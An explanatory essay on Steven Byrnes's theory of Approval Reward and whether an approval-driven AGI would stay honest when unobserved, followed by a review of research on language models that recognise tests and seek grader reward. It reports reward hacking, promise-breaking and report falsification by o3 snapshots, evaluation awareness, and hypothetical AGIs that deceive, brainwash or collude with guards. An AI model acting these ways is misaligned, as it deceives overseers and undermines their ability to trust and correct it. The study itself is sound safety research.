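In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering subsystem, while the learning subsystem starts with random settings and builds a person's whole understanding of the world from experience. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the learning subsystem can learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem determines what it learns.

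The steering subsystem contains the brain's reward function, which scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and also scores dozens of other things. Byrnes uses "reward" only for a signal inside the brain, such as the one a hungry mouse's brain produces while the mouse eats cheese. Whatever the mouse was thinking about just before the signal then seems good in itself, so the mouse comes to desire it. Plans that involve cheese now appeal to the mouse. Byrnes adds in *Social drives 1* (2025) that the brain keeps learning throughout life, so a desire soon disappears if it stops predicting reward.

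This seems to rule out lasting good conduct in private. Suppose a mother praises her son whenever she sees him tidying his room, and he comes to like tidying. He then finds that tidying while she is out brings no praise, so his desire to tidy should shrink to a desire to tidy in front of her, which is reputation management.

Byrnes avoids this conclusion by arguing that people can get a reward just by thinking. Someone may puzzle over an important person's remark, realise an hour later that it was a compliment, and feel a rush of pleasure even though nothing around them has changed.

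Byrnes uses a spider to explain why brains might work this way. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person could feel better by closing her eyes, and she would learn that unseen spiders are fine. He proposes that the brain also learns which thoughts go with the sight of a spider, and that these thoughts can trigger the innate reaction. Thinking about the hidden spider then produces a real negative reward, so she keeps avoiding it.

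If approval works in the same way, the boy who tidies while his mother is out can think of how pleased she would be and get a real reward from the thought. His desire to tidy then keeps predicting reward.

### From praise to pride

Byrnes traces Approval Reward to a circuit that he thinks also produces compassion and spite. Its effect depends on how a person regards someone else and on whether that other person is thinking about them:

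| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| I see them as a friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| I see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with them |

An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses a man called Ahmed to explain the top row. Compassion amounts to wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked amounts to wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about me. The circuit responds strongly when Ahmed has just turned and made eye contact, and he is usually thinking about me then. Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AGI.

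The first step towards pride is direct approval. If Zoe is pleased with what I am doing, and I like or admire her, her pleasure feels good to me. The more important she seems, the stronger the feeling. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

The second step is imagining Zoe's reaction. Impressing her takes time and may fail, but imagining it immediately gives a faint version of the same reward. Byrnes thinks this makes imagining it habit-forming. He would not be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look from the outside 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. That number is his guess, and no experiment has measured it.

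In the third step, the habit shapes a person's self-image. Thinking of oneself as a person with an injured knee involves at least a little thought about how one looks to others, while simply feeling the pain does not. Thoughts about oneself therefore tend to feel good when they fit what one's friends and idols admire. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and his friends admire walkers and laugh at readers. He will come to see walking as what he really wants and reading as a bad habit. Byrnes thinks this also determines what people use their willpower for, and which of their desires they would change if they could.

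Pride of this kind can support long plans as well as good deeds. When a man puts up with discomfort to save for a car he will buy in three months, Byrnes thinks he usually feels pleasure right away, because he is proud of saving and tells his friends about it, or imagines telling them.

This man imagines an audience when he is alone with his savings, though he might sincerely say that he just believes in thrift. Byrnes describes a similar experience. When someone important to him praised one of his blog posts, he felt a strong urge to reread it, and only later concluded that he had been imagining the admirer reading each paragraph. If these imagined scenes can be as faint as he thinks, much of what people experience as an internalised norm may be an imagined audience that they no longer notice.

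### A spider in a sealed box

Suppose Alice could do something her friend Bob would dislike, and she is almost certain that nobody will ever find out. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would still push her away from it, at least in the short term, though the push may be very small. This is because even a weak resemblance to earlier situations in which someone caught her is enough to make the idea feel bad.

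Her certainty doesn't immediately remove the feeling. Byrnes compares it to the anxiety a person can feel sitting on an opaque, sealed box with a giant spider inside, even when they know the spider can't get out.

Whether a small push changes what Alice does depends on how tempted she is. Suppose that breaking the norm is worth 5 to her, that discovery would cost her 20, and that imagining Bob's disapproval costs her g as soon as she considers it. She breaks the norm if

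5 > 20 × p + g,

where p is the chance of discovery. If g is 0, she breaks it whenever p is below 25%. If g is 1, the threshold falls only to 20%, and she still breaks the norm when she is sure of getting away with it. If g is 6, she keeps the norm even when p is zero. So Approval Reward can produce good conduct in complete secrecy, but only when the imagined disapproval outweighs the temptation.

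An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not add any g. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want only to be noticed following rules, rather than to become proud of following them, and to deceive her when that works better. If she pressed the button openly, the robot would eventually try to grab it.

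The button rewards only behaviour that the programmer sees. In Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward responds to thoughts, so a person's own brain can penalise a dishonest plan that nobody else knows about. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature work like the button. Byrnes therefore expects that a brain-like AGI that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning) will have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately include it. He says nobody yet knows how to do that.

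### People with little Approval Reward

Byrnes finds some support for his theory in sociopaths, who he says feel little or no Approval Reward. The psychologist Martha Stout treats appeals for pity as a telltale sign of sociopathy. In Byrnes's view, most people dislike looking pitiful because they want to be admired, but a sociopath can use pity as an effective tactic with no such drawback.

Byrnes suggests that the underlying cause is low physiological arousal, meaning a weak bodily reaction to events and to other people. In his theory, arousal multiplies the strength of the circuit behind Approval Reward but not of most other drives, such as hunger. A sociopath would then want food as much as anyone else but care much less about being liked. He thinks the wish to dominate others comes from a separate drive, so some sociopaths may still have it.

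This is weak evidence that approval in particular keeps people honest. Low arousal would weaken Sympathy Reward too, so a sociopath might cheat a friend either because he doesn't care what the friend thinks of him or because he doesn't care whether the friend suffers. One of Byrnes's readers reported a strong drive to be liked but almost no guilt, which suggests wanting approval may not be enough to produce a conscience. Byrnes replied that the guilt might be present but hard to recognise, and called his answer very speculative.

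He also estimates that something like 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. If so, other motives often outweigh this one, since only about 39% of the students in the Zurich die-rolling experiment were fully honest when nobody could check.

### Winning approval by deceit

An AGI that wants approval might try to get it by lying. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes considers how to prevent this, using an idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Christiano hoped to build "approval-directed agents", which would do only what their human supervisors would want. Byrnes rejects Christiano's proposed training methods, iterated distillation and amplification (the IDA of the title), but wants to keep the goal.

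Byrnes takes his explanation of the idea from a 2018 essay by Abram Demski, another AI researcher. Demski starts with an agent that has a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and compares different ways of using it:

| How the agent chooses a plan | The dishonest plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| By the score its utility function will give later | Rewrite the function so that it gives high scores | The agent does it |
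| By the score its present utility function gives the plan now | The same | The agent rejects it |
| By the approval a person will give later | Deceive or brainwash the person | The agent does it |
| By what the person, as they are now, would think of the plan | The same | The agent rejects it |

In the last row, someone who has not been brainwashed judges the plan to brainwash them, and they are unlikely to approve.

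Byrnes argues that human pride already works like the last row. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty. He greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and a few words of praise from Hugh would mean a lot to him. Suppose Alex is extremely confident that he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. If Alex cared only about Hugh's future approval, he would do it.

But Alex pictures Hugh while still considering the plan. The real Hugh would see only the result, but the imagined Hugh knows about the trick and is appalled. Alex feels bad immediately and drops the plan. Unlike self-signalling, this works even if Alex is sure of his own character.

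Byrnes suggests that an AGI could be in Alex's position and its human supervisor in Hugh's, with honesty standing for a wider set of virtues such as loyalty, obedience and integrity. He admits that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives outweigh his discomfort. Here too, it only matters what Alex believes Hugh values, not what the real Hugh values.

### A test of judging plans in advance

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a related idea on machines. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take steps that lead to high rewards later, including steps that corrupt the later scoring. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to choose each action by looking only at

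immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing how the action turns out.

In one experiment, a language model wrote software tests and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with advance approval earned less measured reward but wrote much better code. In another experiment, the researchers wanted an agent in a simple grid world to score once, with a single block. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct a camera that its reward depended on and then score twice, but with advance approval it did not. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the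 cheating could return.

These results support Demski's point that it matters when the judging happens. They don't show that a machine can feel anything like Alex's pride, because the overseer was outside the agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that such an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Alex can't mislead his imagined Hugh so easily, because this imagined Hugh judges Alex's own thoughts.

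### Who corrects the imagined Hugh?

An AGI would need a learned substitute for its supervisor, because no human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans it might consider. Demski asks what happens when this substitute stops matching the real person. He also points out that even an accurate substitute can't judge plans to develop an advanced technology if the supervisor knows nothing about that technology.

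Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, raised a similar objection in reply to Byrnes. He argued that if the approval an agent imagines doesn't match what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. He added that the people he knows of in philosophy and long-term strategy seem to work mainly for the approval of real people, not of fictional or historical figures.

One reader of Byrnes's work describes this kind of drift. The reader had been unhealthily selfless, and chose a fictional character to replace the person whose approval they imagined. They then began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves, which had almost never happened before. This is only one person's report, but an AGI able to modify itself might make such a change much more easily.

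Wei Dai's objection doesn't show that an AGI would drop its norms when alone, because the AGI might follow mistaken norms as faithfully in private as in public. But regular feedback from the real Hugh would bring back the original problem, since an agent that depends on his reactions has a reason to control what he sees.

Byrnes replied that he has no plan for making AGI safe and was offering only a case study. He said the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds, but their plane did not look like a bird. If even a few people sometimes act from pride, a brain can work that way and researchers can study how. He believes some people act from pride when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. People in the second group resemble Glaucon's slandered man.

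He now doubts that admiring someone like Hugh is the best way to make an AGI honest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he points out that Hugh expresses approval every time he approves of the AGI, though the AGI may not have been honest each time. Seeming honest also affects Hugh's immediate reaction more directly than being honest does, so the AGI would probably first learn to seem honest.

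Byrnes prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves the taste of wine may come to admire people who know about wine, and then take pride in becoming an expert himself. Similarly, an AGI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire clear and truthful people, and take pride in being clear and truthful itself. Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way, but he is unsure how the process works.

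The circuit is also a hypothesis. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet discovered the groups of neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies, and he describes his whole account of social instincts as a sketch. That account has to explain how the brain recognises which of its learned patterns of activity means "someone is insulting me". Programmers would face the same problem, because they would have to find an AGI's concepts of human feelings before they could reward it for thinking that someone was pleased with it. If the proposed circuit is wrong, people like Alex may still exist, but programmers would not know how to build a machine like them.

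## When would an approval-driven AGI only manage its reputation?

An AGI with Approval Reward has an ordinary reason to behave well while people can catch and shame it. It may lose that reason if it becomes so much more capable than people that they no longer can. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates this question through a pessimist and an optimist, each of whom expresses part of his own opinion.

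The pessimist starts with a theory popular among Byrnes's colleagues, that people mostly act to increase their future prestige. When this doesn't feel true, its supporters say, people are deceiving themselves about their motives, which also helps them win prestige. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but he accepts that the motive is real and sometimes strong. A superintelligent system with the same motive could brainwash people into adoring it instead of earning their admiration, and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than anyone can now.

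The pessimist's second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist points out that he imagines this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably discover, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, approval can make people of roughly equal power cooperate, because each can catch and shame the others, but it can't make a very powerful party treat a weak one well.

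Adding more AGIs as guards might not help. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes contrasts people who take pride in following norms with people who follow them only when it benefits them and keep looking for ways around them. He argues that courts, police forces and tax offices work because the first group is large enough to find and remove the second. If every AGI were in the second group, the guards would also break the rules whenever it benefited them, and they might collude with the AGIs they were guarding.

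### The optimist's reply

The optimist agrees that Approval Reward makes people want to impress others in the future, and that this desire could lead a powerful system to manipulate them. But the optimist adds that Approval Reward also makes people proud of what they are doing now. Someone who wants to look good to a cartoon character has no reason to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist. The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which their favourite character compliments them, but the optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

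The pessimist argues that pride needs occasional contact with reality, because people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a debatable example, since his government detained opponents without trial. He also faced elections, so his power was never unchecked. The optimist adds that even if people do need this contact, programmers might discover why and build an AGI that doesn't need it.

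Byrnes's optimist also looks more closely at his own honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, disagreeing with someone in public hardly bothers him, even if that person will think less of him. He concludes that he mainly wants to live up to his picture of himself as honest and correct, and that he fears failing at this in private as well as in public.

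This is weak evidence for a private motive. A listener who doesn't mind a lie may still mention it to someone who does, and readers who admire independent thinkers may think more of Byrnes for disagreeing. Someone who cared only about his reputation among those readers could behave the same way.

The optimist's stronger point is that an AGI that merely disliked the risk of discovery would not be kind. It would harm no one until it had a very good plan, so its supervisors would see only good behaviour until then.

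Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. He does not think it would happen automatically.

### A toy model of secret violations

The inequality for Alice's decision, with letters in place of some of its numbers, can show what such a setup would have to achieve. The figures are only an illustration. An agent breaks a norm if

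g > p × L + k,

where p is still the chance of discovery, g is now what the agent gains, L is the approval it would lose, and k is its private aversion, like Alice's discomfort at imagining Bob's disapproval. Morris and Cushman (2018) put theories of norm-following into the language of reinforcement learning in order to identify which quantities a norm might change. In this model, a norm can work through p and L, which depend on other people, or through k, which doesn't.

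With g = 1 and L = 100, the table shows p × L + k for a pure reputation manager (k = 0) and for an agent that starts with k = 2. The last two rows assume that k shrinks by 10% each time the agent faces the temptation and nobody reacts to what it does.

| Agent | 5% chance of detection | 0.1% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pure reputation manager (k = 0) | 5.00: complies | 0.10: breaks the norm |
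| Agent with a private aversion (k = 2) | 7.00: complies | 2.10: complies |
| The same agent after seven such episodes | 5.96: complies | 1.06: complies |
| The same agent after eight | 5.86: complies | 0.96: breaks the norm |

All four rows look the same when the chance of detection is 5%. A supervisor who saw the agents only at that rate could not tell which would misbehave at 0.1%. The agent with a private aversion also gives no warning before it changes, because it complies after seven episodes exactly as it did at the start.

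The model also shows why the pessimist thinks pride needs real experiences to support it. If one real reaction restored k to 2, the agent would keep the norm as long as it got one at least once in every eight episodes. If k shrank by 1% each time instead of 10%, the agent would first break the norm after 80 episodes without a real reaction. The optimist hopes to adjust an AGI so that it needs less contact with reality, which in this model means making the rate very small or zero.

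Nobody knows whether k would shrink in an AGI, or how fast. Researchers can test whether a mouse is planning ahead by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse that acts from habit must reach the end several times before it behaves differently, while one that plans can change its behaviour immediately. If an AGI's aversion depended on its forecasts of what people would do, k could fall to zero as soon as the AGI realised that nobody would ever react. Byrnes expects k to fall more slowly, as fear of the spider in the sealed box does.

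People seem to care somewhat about their reputation even in situations where it can't matter. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) asked why people punish selfish strangers in anonymous one-shot games, and they argue that people often assume, as a rule of thumb, that their reputation is at stake. In their experiments, people punished more when they couldn't show they were trustworthy by sharing money, even though nobody would have known about either act. This pattern was stronger among people who tended to deliberate less. If part of k is a rule of thumb that careful thought weakens, an AGI that thought carefully about every decision might have a lower k than most people.

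### What power changes besides the chance of detection

Power can affect every term in the model, not just p, which is the pessimist's focus. A more capable agent can usually gain more by breaking a norm. A system able to take control of a country's computers, for example, would face larger temptations than a clerk who could steal stamps. If g rises from 1 to 3, the agent with a k of 2 breaks the norm at once when the chance of detection is 0.1%, without any fading.

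Power can also make other people's opinions matter less. *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* cites research in which powerful people were less sensitive to disapproval, paid less attention to others and tended to choose norms that served their own interests. In the model, this lowers L. If L falls from 100 to 10, a pure reputation manager breaks the norm even when the chance of detection is 5%.

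Byrnes's theory suggests how this could happen in an AGI. He thinks another person's disapproval may fail to hurt someone who

- isn't paying attention to that person,
- pays attention without triggering the brain's automatic social response,
- sees the person as an enemy,
- sees the person as unimportant, or
- mistakenly feels that the person is pleased.

The fourth condition is particularly worrying if an AGI is far more capable than people. Most people don't care what a pigeon thinks of them, and an AGI might come to see humans in much the same way. Its private aversion would then weaken too, because imagined disapproval from someone unimportant doesn't hurt much either.

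Disapproval is unpleasant, so people also have a motive to bring these conditions about. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends dislike his interests may stop mentioning them, or drift away and find friends who share those interests. Powerful people have more choice of company and often surround themselves with flatterers. The flatterers may have started out frank and then changed, because Approval Reward makes people especially keen to please those they consider important. An AGI could likewise, without lying, seek out the people who are easiest to please.

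### People whom nobody can punish

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York provided a natural test of how people behave when the law can't be enforced against them. Until November 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million, in about five years. The city then gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

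Violations varied widely around the average. Kuwait's diplomats collected nearly 250 unpaid violations each per year, while those from Sweden, Norway and Canada had none. Diplomats from countries with more corruption, as measured by surveys, had significantly more. In the model's terms, diplomats with the same immunity seem to have arrived with very different values of k. Some countries' diplomats kept a clean record for years without any threat of a fine.

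The study tests the effect of punishment more than the effect of secrecy, because the police saw the cars and recorded each violation, and immunity removed only the penalty. A Swedish diplomat might have paid for his parking because he respected the rule, or because he didn't want a newspaper in Stockholm to print the city's records. The 98% fall doesn't show that the offenders lacked a conscience, since some of them may have thought parking rules too trivial to be a moral matter.

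Researchers have also given people power at random, so the results can't be explained by selfish people being more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, let leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options.

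A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. More honest people were less corrupt at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. This result fits the pessimist's prediction better than the diplomats' record does. But the participants were playing a game with strangers, where people may feel freer to be selfish than in a job they have held for years.

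### Two routes to pride

Whether an AGI has a lasting private aversion may depend on how it comes to value honesty. Byrnes describes two routes, which he sees as the ends of a spectrum. On the person-first route, someone adopts the values of people he admires. On the desire-first route, he first enjoys something for its own sake, and this enjoyment gradually becomes part of his self-image. For example, a child may take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire it, or because she loves the films.

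Byrnes suggests that programmers taking the person-first route could choose whose approval the AGI wants by using software that recognises a particular person on video. Parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. But programmers would have much less control over what the AGI learned to do to win that approval.

Suppose that Hugh, the supervisor whom the AGI admires, reads 100 of its reports and praises every one that looks honest to him. The numbers are again invented:

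| | Looks honest to Hugh | Looks dishonest to Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 90 reports, all praised | 5 reports, none praised |
| Is dishonest | 5 reports, all praised | 0 reports |

Whether the system looks honest predicts Hugh's reaction in all 100 cases, while whether it is honest predicts his reaction in only 90, so a system that learns from his reactions will learn to look honest. In the 90 cases where the two coincide, Hugh can't tell which he is rewarding. Adam Smith distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it, and Hugh's reactions mainly teach the desire for praise.

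Byrnes doubts that programmers could preserve an honest motive by stopping the training after the AGI learns honesty but before it learns deception. He thinks it would learn to seem honest first, because that is easier. He expects the person-first route to produce an ordinary drive for status, and an AGI willing to lie, cheat and steal for approval. Its good behaviour would resemble that of a toddler who leaves the forbidden toys alone only while her mother keeps reminding her.

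An AGI that took pride in being helpful might still be dishonest. Most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree. An AGI that learned this idea of helpfulness could flatter people in private as well as in public, and sincerely believe it was virtuous.

This is why Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. An AGI's dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding don't depend on Hugh. If these feelings supported its pride in honesty, that pride might last when nobody reacted, because the AGI would still enjoy getting things right. In the toy model, this would be a reason for k not to shrink.

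An AGI can hate being confused without minding whether other people are. Nearly any system that pursues goals will want accurate beliefs, including a skilled liar. However, Byrnes proposes two ways in which a private pleasure could become a social virtue. In the first, someone who loves wine comes to admire wine experts, and then takes pride in being one.

The second is less clear. People often feel as if others share their enthusiasms. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game, then beams with joy, although the adult keeps saying that he doesn't care. Byrnes used to think this came from a mistaken belief that other people's minds are like one's own. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct that mistake, and might then lose the wish to share what it knew. He now leans towards the explanation that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about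 others interfere with each other, without any false belief. Such interference would be more likely to survive in an intelligent system, but he is still quite uncertain about this explanation and considers the question important to settle.

He also admits that nobody who knew a lot about algorithms but nothing about humans would design an honest machine this way. His pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on such a convoluted design when the system may gain unprecedented power. His optimist takes this as a sign that researchers may have overlooked simpler designs.

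Even on the desire-first route, Byrnes would still have the AGI want some approval from real people, because it is supposed to share its insights with them and because wanting their approval can encourage respect for democratic fairness. That desire can also lead to flattery and brainwashing, so he thinks programmers would have to balance it against the AGI's other motives.

### Should an AGI's reactions keep changing?

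If unanswered temptations weaken an AGI's private aversion, one remedy is to stop it from learning from them, but this creates another problem, which Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Visceral reactions are immediate feelings that something is good or bad. An AGI would learn them from examples that people or software had labelled, for instance as honest or dishonest.

An AGI might learn to recoil from telling Hugh anything false. If it keeps learning from his reactions, it may eventually write reports too complicated for him to check. He will then praise the convincing ones, and the AGI's sense of what is honest will drift towards whatever convinces him. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it.

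If the AGI stops learning from Hugh's reactions, its aversion to false statements stays the same while its understanding of the world changes. It may discover that it can mislead Hugh without saying anything false, through thousands of small choices about what to emphasise, and its aversion may not apply to these at all. In the toy model, k would still be 2 for the lies the AGI knew about during training, but might be close to zero for a method it invented later.

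Byrnes says he kept going around in circles because both options seemed unacceptable at first. He now thinks that, if he has to choose, an AGI should mostly keep learning, because people already live this way. Fixing values such as opposition to torture poses a related dilemma. It rules out moral progress and may make the system brittle, but without it programmers can't predict what the AGI will eventually want. Byrnes again leans towards leaving the values open to change, and hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the ones it cared about.

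Continued learning makes the power imbalance harder to deal with. An AGI that keeps learning from people's reactions will also keep learning that they don't react to what they can't see. Byrnes's preference for continued learning therefore means relying more on the desire-first route, or on imagined disapproval that remains painful without reinforcement from real people. But stopping the learning wouldn't make an AGI kind either. Byrnes says he used to overrate this idea and now thinks that, on its own, it produces something more like a phobia or risk aversion.

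An AGI might follow norms faithfully while changing them. Byrnes's pessimist imagines one that wants to maximise human pleasure and also to respect society's standards. It could gradually shift those standards, perhaps without intending to, until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist replies that an AGI proud of its virtues would notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes no longer thinks this problem is impossible to solve in principle, but he says it could still happen if programmers got the balance between the two motives wrong.

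### How far do the human cases apply?

The diplomats and the leaders in the experiments had much less power than the AGI that Byrnes imagines. They could be selfish without consequences in one small area but depended on other people for almost everything else. Even a dictator needs guards and doctors and has to worry about what they think. Byrnes assumes that a superintelligence could disempower humanity if it wanted to. No human example shows what happens to pride under those conditions, so good conduct by powerful people is only modest evidence that an AGI would behave well.

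Bad conduct by powerful people is imperfect evidence too. Outside experiments, people who reach high office may have wanted power more than most and had weaker scruples from the start. Programmers could also leave out some human drives that make power dangerous, such as spite. But an AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people who could correct it while it was still weak, so the drives that produce a conscience in a child might not produce one in an AGI.

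An AGI could also change itself more easily than a person can. Byrnes thinks his proposals, if they work at all, would produce an AGI that chooses to keep its motives, but he says he hasn't considered this very carefully. When a reader asked whether an AGI might tamper with its inner source of approval or find clever ways to fool people, he replied that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

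Byrnes hopes to make progress by studying why people differ. Some adults care about finding the truth and others about telling people what they want to hear, and he believes much of the difference comes from the strengths of their innate drives. He plans to compare his theory with the large body of research on personality. If he is right, programmers might learn how strong to make each drive in an AGI, but they would need a detailed theory that does not exist yet.

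## Do present-day AI systems behave differently when they believe they are tested?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, but companies already train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by rewarding work that gets approval. These models lack the innate social drives Byrnes describes. They first learn to predict text, mostly written by humans, and pick up human habits of reasoning from it, including some tendency to go along with a group. Later, during reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that tests computer code.

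A grader is more like the programmer with the reward button than like Hugh, whom Alex admires. Language models therefore provide evidence about training for approval in general, but little about whether Approval Reward would work.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A reward-hacking model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model works out what would score highly and does that. A model can seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could cheat on a coding test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and write honest code instead. It behaves as its designers hoped, but it does so to protect its score, as a person might behave well to protect his reputation.

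### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal activity. They can then strengthen or weaken that pattern, which they call steering.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) takes its name from the claim that workers at an American factory worked harder because researchers were studying them. It reports how often three models showed evaluation awareness on 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems:

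| Model | Steered away from awareness | No steering | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 13.0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0% | 7.1% | 19.1% |

The probe was trained on a different set of prompts, so it seems to detect something more general than the wording of one test.

Awareness of being tested can grow during training. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, counted how often OpenAI's o3 model remarked that a task looked like an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run, according to the Chinese news report *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026).

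Models may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises what Anthropic has published about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers steered against the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

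That last result shows that the representation affects behavior, but not that the behavior was insincere. A student who thinks about what the examiner is asking for will usually write a better answer, and would do worse if something stopped her from doing so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and his colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changed. "Belief" here means information that shapes the model's answers and actions, whether or not it involves anything like human conviction.

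The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and training manuals, that described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on it. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test and do whatever it thought the testers hoped to see.

In early trials, a model that learned that one authority preferred a certain style of code often concluded that other authorities would like it too. A change in style could then mean that the model was trying to please its users. So the researchers set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and another copy learned the reverse. They measured

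gap = (use of A when the grader prefers A) − (use of A when users prefer A).

If the first copy used style A 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It generally identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

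They then studied four snapshots of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed little during training, which suggests that it had not simply become more responsive to authority.

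The most revealing test involved a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. The snapshots broke their promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
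| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

The late snapshot already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty brought the rate down to 9%. Anyone who tested only the copy that had learned this would have seen it keep its promises 91% of the time and might have concluded that it had internalised a norm.

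Højmark and colleagues also tested models that another organisation had rewarded for cheating on coding tasks. For one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. The invented documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, so learning to cheat for reward seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

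The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. These snapshots also had not gone through the safety training that released models get. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

This failure is hard to interpret. Højmark and his colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, so a first attempt on a new model may miss a real effect. But so much adjustment also gives researchers more chances to settle on a version that produces the result they expect. Their check on models with known loyalties makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. For now, the result strongly demonstrates that training can produce a reward seeker, but it is weak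 evidence about how often this happens.

### Why might training favour reward-seeking?

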